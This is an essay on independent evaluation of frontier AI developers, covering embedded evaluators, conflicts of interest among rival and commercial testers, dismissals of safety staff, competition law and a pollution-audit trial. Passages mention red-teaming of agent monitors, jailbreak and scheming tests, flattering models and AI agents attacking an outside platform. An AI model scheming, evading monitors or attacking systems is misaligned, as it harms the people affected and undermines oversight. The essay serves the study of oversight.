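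One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. That would protect secrets, but it could stop staff from speaking frankly. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems fair for individuals, but applying it to a whole organisation would limit that organisation to one company at a time and prevent studies that compare several companies, such as METR's study of internal models.

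Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions.

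These replies do not refute all of the original story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's denial covered only whole texts, but a company can change a report considerably by removing passages. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are ordinary between technology companies and their suppliers, but they are a bigger problem in an evaluation because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

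Anthropic appears to have softened its position by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reuters published its account of the talks the following week, and Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. The change therefore seems to have begun before the publicity, though the companies may have known that the story was coming.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

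Anthropic announced the next day that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

Each exclusion has good reasons. Customers, for example, have not agreed to let METR read their conversations. But the exclusions also remove evidence. Without customer data, the team may find it harder to tell how a model behaves outside tests. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers may direct part of the inquiry, and legal privilege could then cover some of the documents an evaluator most needs. A model's architecture can affect whether it reasons in words that people can read, a major concern among safety researchers in 2026.

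Amodei's essay offered access like an employee's, including to training pipelines, and did not mention these exclusions where it set out the commitment. The criticism that Anthropic delivered less than it promised therefore has some force, particularly on architecture. Anthropic could answer that many employees cannot see everything either, and that METR's staff have about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. That answer is sound if those assessors can see enough, which is one thing an outside evaluator should check.

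Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it does not reveal the information withheld. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a public complaint would be embarrassing and draw attention to the missing passage. But readers would have no way to judge who was right, and the reported terms do not mention an arbiter who could read the full text and decide. An arbiter could be useful even if it could publish only its ruling.

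Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
- The third adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second. METR is in this tier.

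SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and greater publication rights afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, a commercial evaluator, and talking to Hugging Face.

The tiers have a sensible purpose, because a developer needs some experience with an evaluator before sharing its most sensitive records. But they also create a conflict of interest. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review, and Anthropic will read that same review before deciding whether to promote SecureBio to a higher tier. Even if Anthropic is fair, an evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its criticism. A fixed date for promotion, or criteria that an outsider applies, would remove much of this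 pressure.

### What six people can cover

A team of six has to leave most of a frontier AI developer's work unexamined, because the company trains, tests and uses models continuously. In the OpenAI investigation, three people spent six days at the company on one incident, kept analysing and writing between visits, and still delegated most of their analysis to AI.

A small team can still find serious faults when it picks a narrow target. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The number of evaluators probably matters less than whether they can choose where to look and whether the company knows in advance. Tax authorities audit only some returns, which works because taxpayers can't tell which ones they will pick. Six evaluators with unrestricted choice might deter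 more misconduct than 30 who follow an agreed schedule, but they still could not assure the public that nothing was wrong in the areas they had not examined.

In the weeks after the announcement, METR published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, published on 5 November, covered the risks of automated research. METR lists both as external reviews, the description it has used since 2025, and does not credit them to the embedded team, so they are weak evidence of what embedding has added. A report by the team on something Anthropic had not already chosen to write about would be stronger evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he included them in his proposals for legislation.

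### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Both men linked their dismissals to their dealings with evaluators. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property.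 He denied leaking any.

Wang gave a different account, saying that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had failed to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR (in a report republished by KJZZ) that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the employees described. It did not specify the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

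Outsiders cannot settle this dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it could not properly disclose, and the three employees had reason to favor their own version. Whoever is right, an employee who sees the company dismiss METR's main contact and does not know which rule he broke is safest telling METR as little as possible. Evaluators rely on employees to explain where records are and which ones are incomplete. At OpenAI, the investigators had needed researchers' help to understand how the company had assembled its data.

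The three employees asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and maintain open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. The employees also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of the company, thezvi called this a key early test. Clear rules would protect OpenAI too, since it could then show exactly what a dismissed employee had done wrong. The harder problem is that a company can retaliate against an employee and describe it as punishment for a breach of confidentiality. Private interviews would help only if managers could not find out who had said what.

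METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have had no independent knowledge of the facts, or it may have wanted to protect its relationship with OpenAI. Either way, an evaluator that can return only if the company invites it has a reason to stay silent.

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise. One METR employee and one Redwood employee had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses. The publication suggests that OpenAI had not cut METR off, although much of the work may have been done before the dismissals.

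### Dependence without payment

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 from donors including The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), several foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. No developer can therefore punish it by withholding a fee, which puts METR in a much better position than an auditor paid by the company it audits.

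METR's free use of models is a smaller financial tie, and METR could probably afford to pay for them. The credits for the OpenAI investigation were worth $400,000, less than 1 per cent of the new commitments. Paying the normal price would make METR's claim of financial independence simpler and easier to believe, although more extensive testing might make the cost significant.

METR also gets things from developers that money cannot replace. During the investigation, OpenAI raised METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) per minute. It also let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block work on cyberattacks, which the investigators called crucial. An ordinary customer could not count on buying this access, and nobody outside a developer can run its unreleased models without permission. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former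 US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Recruitment also links METR to the developers. METR needs people who understand current research well enough to challenge a developer's arguments, and Elizabeth Barnes, writing about METR's work, noted that it competes directly with the developers for them. Some staff will presumably move between METR and companies it has assessed. A large budget helps keep good people, but few non-profits can match what a leading AI company pays.

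METR could also be inclined to find evidence of danger, because its mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and its staff and donors take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The published reviews show little sign of this, since METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that particular models posed little risk. The mission probably has more effect on which subjects METR chooses to examine. A developer that relied on METR alone would get little scrutiny of harms such as discrimination or invasion of privacy.

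METR's security record gives developers a more legitimate reason for caution. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public AI models. The key was in a largely AI-written app on a personal cloud server where a METR researcher had been running agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the thieves used $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer had supplied for free. In May METR saw attackers systematically probe its public systems and try, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data. After investigating with its security consultants, METR (2026) concluded that neither incident had exposed sensitive information, and it published what had happened.

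Neither incident involved the systems of a company under inspection, and METR's staff at Anthropic work on Anthropic's hardware, which should reduce the risk. But an organisation with people inside several developers would be a valuable target for anyone who wanted all of those developers' secrets. Developers can fairly ask such an evaluator to meet high security standards. They could also use security as a pretext to keep out an evaluator they dislike, and the developer currently decides whether the evaluator meets the standard.

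## Overseers that build or sell AI: rival developers and commercial evaluators

METR had to use OpenAI's own models to investigate OpenAI. A rival developer has comparable models, tools and researchers of its own, and a large commercial firm can hire on a larger scale than a non-profit can. Both also have a larger financial stake in the findings than METR does.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

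In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). All six models were already public. Each company used the other's API, the interface that lets outside programmers send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests.

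The access was narrower than an employee's. Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, although OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface Anthropic's tools best supported. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's and at keeping a password secret. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. In tests for scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

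Anthropic judged none of the models egregiously misaligned and rated o3 as highly as its own models or higher. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In simulated conversations with background instructions that encouraged compliance, they helped with requests for drug recipes, spyware and plans for terrorist attacks, usually without much persuasion. Every model except o3 flattered its users to some degree. The report's summary ranks o4-mini with o3, but o4-mini did worse on many measures in one set of tests.

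So neither company used the exchange to disparage a competitor. This is encouraging, but they had little reason to do so. The models were already on sale, so a bad result couldn't delay a launch. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on it, and they shared results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

The tests could unintentionally favour one side. A Claude model wrote the simulated conversations in Anthropic's largest set of tests, and another Claude model graded them. The grader usually didn't know which model it was grading, but it applied Anthropic's idea of good behaviour. One of OpenAI's tests instead put OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage, because its testers had built it by searching for prompts that defeated those models. They therefore expected Claude to do well on it. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

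### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On 1 August, after the testing and before publication, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while preparing GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. According to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

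Despite the timing, Anthropic was probably not retaliating for bad test results. It cut off a different team at OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the two events unrelated, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Anthropic promised to keep providing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

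That promise is harder to apply than it sounds. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and also on their responses to material about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse. The tests on harmful material are safety tests, but a competitor also learns from them how its next model compares. Because Anthropic controlled the API, it decided whether a test counted as research or competition.

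The exchange was voluntary, and either company could have withdrawn. Neither could compel the other to reveal unreleased models or training data, correct a fault, or delay a release.

Outsiders who lack even a voluntary arrangement may struggle to test the model at all. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, reports that independent testers of Claude Fable 5 got a refusal when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt sent through the API. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, and a tester who overlooked it would have graded Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

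### Faculty and Accenture

Developers often pay for outside tests. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators for their time, and xAI has commissioned tests without naming the testers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). An evaluator that belongs to a larger company may have other business with the developer.

Faculty, a British AI company, was already working on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic when the consulting firm Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, which has about 799,000 staff, to supply embedded evaluators led by Faculty. The evaluators would attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behaved as intended, and test safeguards.

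Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture described its share more loosely as investment in AI safety, so some of it could go to other things. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

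Accenture can at least afford to lose the fee. If Accenture received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be less than 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of about $70 billion, far below the usual limits of 10 or 15 per cent.

But Accenture also makes money from Claude. It helps clients deploy the model, and it is jointly funding a Claude Center of Excellence with Anthropic inside Accenture, where the two companies plan to design AI products for businesses. A damaging report on Claude could make those products harder to sell. Accenture is hardly a third party in ISO/IEC terms, since it has both a user's and a seller's interest in Claude.

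*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the researchers' public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum (September 2026), would bar an evaluating organisation from having "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture appears to fail this test. It could answer that knowing how businesses use Claude makes it a better evaluator, which Anthropic gave as a reason for choosing it. That knowledge is useful, but Accenture could share it with an evaluator that doesn't sell Claude.

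Marc Warner is both chief executive of Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture, so he would be on both sides of any barrier between Accenture's evaluators and its sales staff. The barrier would be of little use unless someone with no responsibility for Accenture's other AI business ran the evaluations.

Reuters reported that in October Anthropic gave METR wider access and publication rights than it gave its other evaluators, including its commercial partner.

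### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, has been in talks to evaluate Anthropic. It hosts openly available models and supports chips from many manufacturers, so its customers value its neutrality. At the end of 2025 it turned down $500 million from Nvidia because its managers didn't want a dominant investor able to influence their decisions, according to InfoCity's *Nvidia намерена приобрести Hugging Face за $12,9 млрд* (2026). Less than a year later, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026).

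Nvidia has reasons to want both a harsh verdict on Anthropic and a lenient one. It develops its own open models, called Nemotron, and wants open models to stay competitive with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, report claims*. Anthropic and OpenAI are also working on chips that could reduce their need for Nvidia's. But Nvidia sells computing hardware to the whole industry, and in November 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A finding against Claude could help Nvidia's models while lowering the value of its investment.

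Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that Nvidia has strong incentives to keep Hugging Face open to many suppliers, because wide use of open models increases demand for computing hardware (*Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*). His argument is reasonable for the platform, but it doesn't apply to evaluations of a company whose models are closed.

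Hugging Face also has its own views on how to make AI safe. After the July attack, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and that it "will be solved in the open", according to Common Dreams. He may be right, but any fault his staff found at a closed developer would support his case.

The researchers' letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators. Whether this rules out Hugging Face depends on the definition of "frontier AI company". Nvidia signed the White House Accord as a company with frontier models to control, but it might not qualify under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which depends on how far a developer is behind the state of the art.

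The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, also has a longer standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar control by one. Disclosure may be enough for a small holding, because a minority investor usually can't rewrite a report. Anthropic, for example, took part in a $50 million funding round in 2025 for Goodfire, one of the outside assessors OpenAI appointed in November. Nvidia's control of Hugging Face calls for more than disclosure, because an owner can replace the managers who publish the reports.

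Microsoft had a similar mixture of interests when it tested GPT-5 before release. More than 70 of its experts took part over several weeks. miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. It therefore lacked the independence expected of a third party. Microsoft also competes with OpenAI by building its own AI models.

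### Irregular

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several frontier developers, ran tests in which Anthropic's models reached outside companies. Researchers had left off Claude's normal cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. A configuration error in the outside test environment gave the models access to the internet, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the models had not technically escaped, because someone had connected them by mistake.

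Irregular depends on developers for business, and some of its investors also have stakes in them. Sequoia Capital, which co-led an $80 million investment in Irregular in 2025, owns shares in OpenAI. There is no public sign that this has influenced a test.

When an evaluator's equipment may have failed, as in this incident, the evaluator has a reason to blame the model and the developer has a reason to blame the evaluator, so neither should have the final say on what went wrong. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also need to be inspected, because they handle models with the safeguards off. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests after the breach and later resumed them with new controls. This was sensible, but it also meant that the company under evaluation decided when its evaluators could work.

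### Whether judging frontier AI takes a frontier developer

The case for giving rival developers a role is that they are skilled at testing models. A model's first answers may not reveal what it can do, so testers have to draw out its abilities with better prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, a process called elicitation. Developers do this every day and keep many of their methods private. Testers with weaker methods may declare a model harmless because they missed abilities that a determined criminal could draw out.

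In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio recalls someone at a developer saying that outside evaluators were very slow and that developers were "just far better at eliciting capabilities from our models". The remark is second-hand, and the speaker had an interest in the question. But a 2026 Fortune opinion article arguing for outside verification also concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence. OpenAI said that Anthropic had tried situations outside its usual tests, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing, and Anthropic wrote that no single team could explore every useful idea.

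Developers cause some of the outside evaluators' weakness. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. A developer that gives testers two weeks with a filtered model can't fairly cite the result as proof that outsiders lack skill.

A neutral body can also draw on developers' expertise and tools without giving those developers authority over their rivals. Researchers change employers, and developers can lend models, as OpenAI did to METR, or share tests. Anthropic was preparing to release some of its test materials for others to use when it published its results on OpenAI, and OpenAI found its own tests fairly easy to run on Claude. A rival could write a test for the neutral body or lend it a specialist, and the body would then run the test and interpret the results.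 The body would still depend somewhat on the lender, which could withdraw its help, and a borrowed model might score answers that resemble its own more favorably. Using models from two developers would reduce both risks.

Rumman Chowdhury made a blunter objection in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). She said that letting the builders decide what harm their models do was like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. The comparison is a little unfair to companies that test a competitor's models, since they have a reason to expose a rival's faults. But her objection does expose a gap in the argument from skill, because knowing how to find a fault doesn't give anyone a reason to report it honestly.

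### Opposite biases: an invented example

Suppose a developer is about to launch a model and an overseer must decide whether to halt it for three months. The numbers here are invented. If the model is safe, the halt costs the public $100 million in lost benefits. If the model has a serious fault, launching it costs the public $900 million. An impartial overseer should halt the launch when the chance of a serious fault is above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, halting (90 per cent of $100 million) and launching (10 per cent of $900 million) have the same expected cost of $90 million.

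The decision could instead fall to a rival that would gain $80 million in sales from any delay, or to a supplier that would lose $300 million in future contracts if it halted its client. This example generously assumes that both care about the public's losses as much as their own.

| Overseer | Its own gain or loss from a halt | Halts when the chance of a serious fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | None | 10% |
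| Rival | Gains $80 million | 2% |
| Supplier | Loses $300 million | 40% |

The rival halts a launch that should go ahead when the chance of a fault is 5 per cent, and the supplier allows a launch that it should stop when the chance is 25 per cent. Both errors can happen without anyone lying, if each overseer is slightly more easily persuaded by evidence that suits it.

A penalty that corrects either overseer's bias makes the other's worse. Fining overseers about $89 million for each false alarm would raise the risk at which the rival halts a launch to the impartial 10 per cent, but it would also raise the supplier's threshold from 40 per cent to about 45. Charging overseers for faults they miss would correct the supplier, but the charge would have to be $3 billion. That is ten times the value of the contracts at stake, because the supplier loses those contracts after every halt but pays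 the charge only when a fault turns up. The same charge would make the rival halt launches at a risk of 0.5 per cent.

Real rivals may be gentler than the one in this example, because a scandal at one developer can bring regulation on all of them. Two companies that inspect each other can also trade leniency, which might be another reason the 2025 reports were so polite. The example leaves out companies like Nvidia, which can have both biases at once.

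### Which remedies suit which bias

Recusal is easy to apply to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic openly compete, so neither should vote on whether to halt the other's model. A commercial evaluator would have to choose between evaluating a developer and doing other business with it. Accenture, for example, could evaluate Anthropic or sell Claude, and another firm could take over the work it gave up.

A rule that excluded everyone with any connection to the industry would leave very few evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that even the AI Evaluator Forum's members are closely tied to AI companies through donors and staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has similarly criticised METR for its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, though METR refuses money from AI companies. Evaluators should disclose these ties, but they are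 weaker than a contract to sell the product being inspected.

Information barriers address the risk to trade secrets, which is serious when the inspector is a rival. A researcher who has seen how a competitor trains its models can't forget it on returning to work. Commercial evaluators pose a milder risk, because Faculty and Irregular work for several developers and could accidentally pass knowledge between them. Rivals could keep their specialists on a separate team for a year or more after an inspection, though few good researchers would accept that. Often it would be simpler for rivals to supply the tests and never see the results. Like clean teams in mergers, these measures don't remove the motive to skew the verdict.

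Criteria published in advance work well against false alarms from rivals. If they specify what result justifies a halt, a rival has to show that the model produced it, and others can repeat the test. A commercial evaluator can get around the same criteria by running tests that are unlikely to find that result. OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This prevents misunderstandings, but it also lets the developer keep an awkward subject out of the tests. Commercial evaluators therefore need a minimum set of tests that the client can't reduce, and someone else should repeat a sample of their work.

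The researchers' letter recommends that each developer have several evaluators, who should be free to explain where they disagree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has likewise warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

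Each of the four has its own focus, however, so they don't check one another's work. To expose a lenient evaluator, at least two evaluators have to examine the same question without seeing each other's answers. They also need different funders, or they may share the same bias. Paying all of them from a common pool, as Anthropic says it eventually wants, would give evaluators less reason to please a client, provided that the client didn't also choose who got the work.

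A right of appeal protects a developer from a rival's false alarm, because the developer has good reason to use it. It doesn't help when a supplier overlooks a fault, because the developer won't appeal a clean report. Someone else would need the right to reopen the case, such as a regulator, another evaluator or an employee who knows what the report missed.

The most useful protection against a rival is to separate the power to test from the power to halt. The rival could submit evidence to a body with no stake in the market, and that body would decide whether to halt. Oversight would still draw on most of the rival's skill, but the rival could not delay a competitor on its own word. This separation does little to restrain a supplier, which can do harm by withholding evidence. For suppliers, it matters more who chooses and pays them.

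### The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

Rivals can also oversee each other through a joint body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after seven technology companies made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. The founders promised an advisory board and a public library of technical solutions. Membership was open to organisations that had developed and deployed a frontier model, which excluded charities, universities and most of the people AI might harm.

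Marketplace noted that the forum had no concrete targets for judging whether its work succeeded. The forum's members fund it and decide what information it gets, and it can't stop a release or punish anyone. Chowdhury called it a step in the right direction but wanted governments and civil society to join quickly. The forum is clearly useful as a place for engineers to compare methods and warn each other about new attacks, but if it served as a regulator, it would have the same weakness as the accord, under which the largest companies write the standards.

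Competition law limits what such a body can do. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. AI developers who agreed to hold back their models for safety reasons could face the same objection, although a court might be more lenient toward a short pause tied to a specific danger.

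A second case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), involved a rival's false alarm. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. An executive of the market's dominant company was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He had the expertise the committee needed, but also a commercial interest in getting rid of a competitor. He helped arrange an inquiry to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the reply, on the society's letterhead, suggested that they could be dangerous. His company's salesmen showed the reply to customers. Hydrolevel sued, and the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, though it was a non-profit and its leadership had not approved the scheme.

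The legal risk to AI developers depends on what they share and what they agree to do about it. Sharing a warning about a security hole is fairly safe, but sharing release dates, prices or plans for computing power is much riskier because it helps companies avoid competing. Passing such information through a shared auditor doesn't make it lawful, since competitors can collude through a go-between. Developers can ask the US Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a proposed scheme, which would reduce the uncertainty. They could also send the warning to a public authority with the legal power to order a halt, so that rivals wouldn't have to agree on anything.

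## Evidence from other industries on who chooses and pays the inspector

There is little data on how much AI evaluators soften their findings for the developers that choose or pay them. Other industries have relied for decades on inspectors chosen or paid by the companies they inspect. The strongest evidence comes from factories in India, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, then sent a second team to measure the pollution again.

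### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certificates for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

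Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that auditors, plants and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors could hardly charge so little without skipping some of the measurements.

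The economists ran their trial with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
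- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks came without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and used the same methods at the same spots.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The quarter of auditors furthest from the back-checks got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average stayed the same.

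Near the end of the second year, the researchers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors, which let them compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant passes without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent.

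| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average pollution in the final survey | 0.08 | about −0.14 |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | 60% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

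The final survey took place about six months after the last audit. The table gives average pollution in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, with zero as the average back-check reading. Plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations cleaner. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. However, those plants had bad records, and their readings were probably genuine.

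The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants probably cut pollution the most because an honest report was likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where plants were less than 50 per cent over the limit.

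### Why the trial cannot separate the four changes

All the plants under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks at the same time, and accuracy pay a year later. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and groups that small would not have given reliable results.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting pollution until then. But other changes affecting those plants at the start of the second year could also have contributed to the jump, so this evidence is weaker than the trial's main result.

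The changes also depend on one another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor has ten clients, each worth $50,000 in future profit, and finds that one of them is over the limit. If the auditor reports this, the client hires someone else and the auditor loses $50,000. If it lies and a back-check exposes the lie, it loses its certificate and all ten clients, worth $500,000. An auditor that cares only about money will lie whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent.

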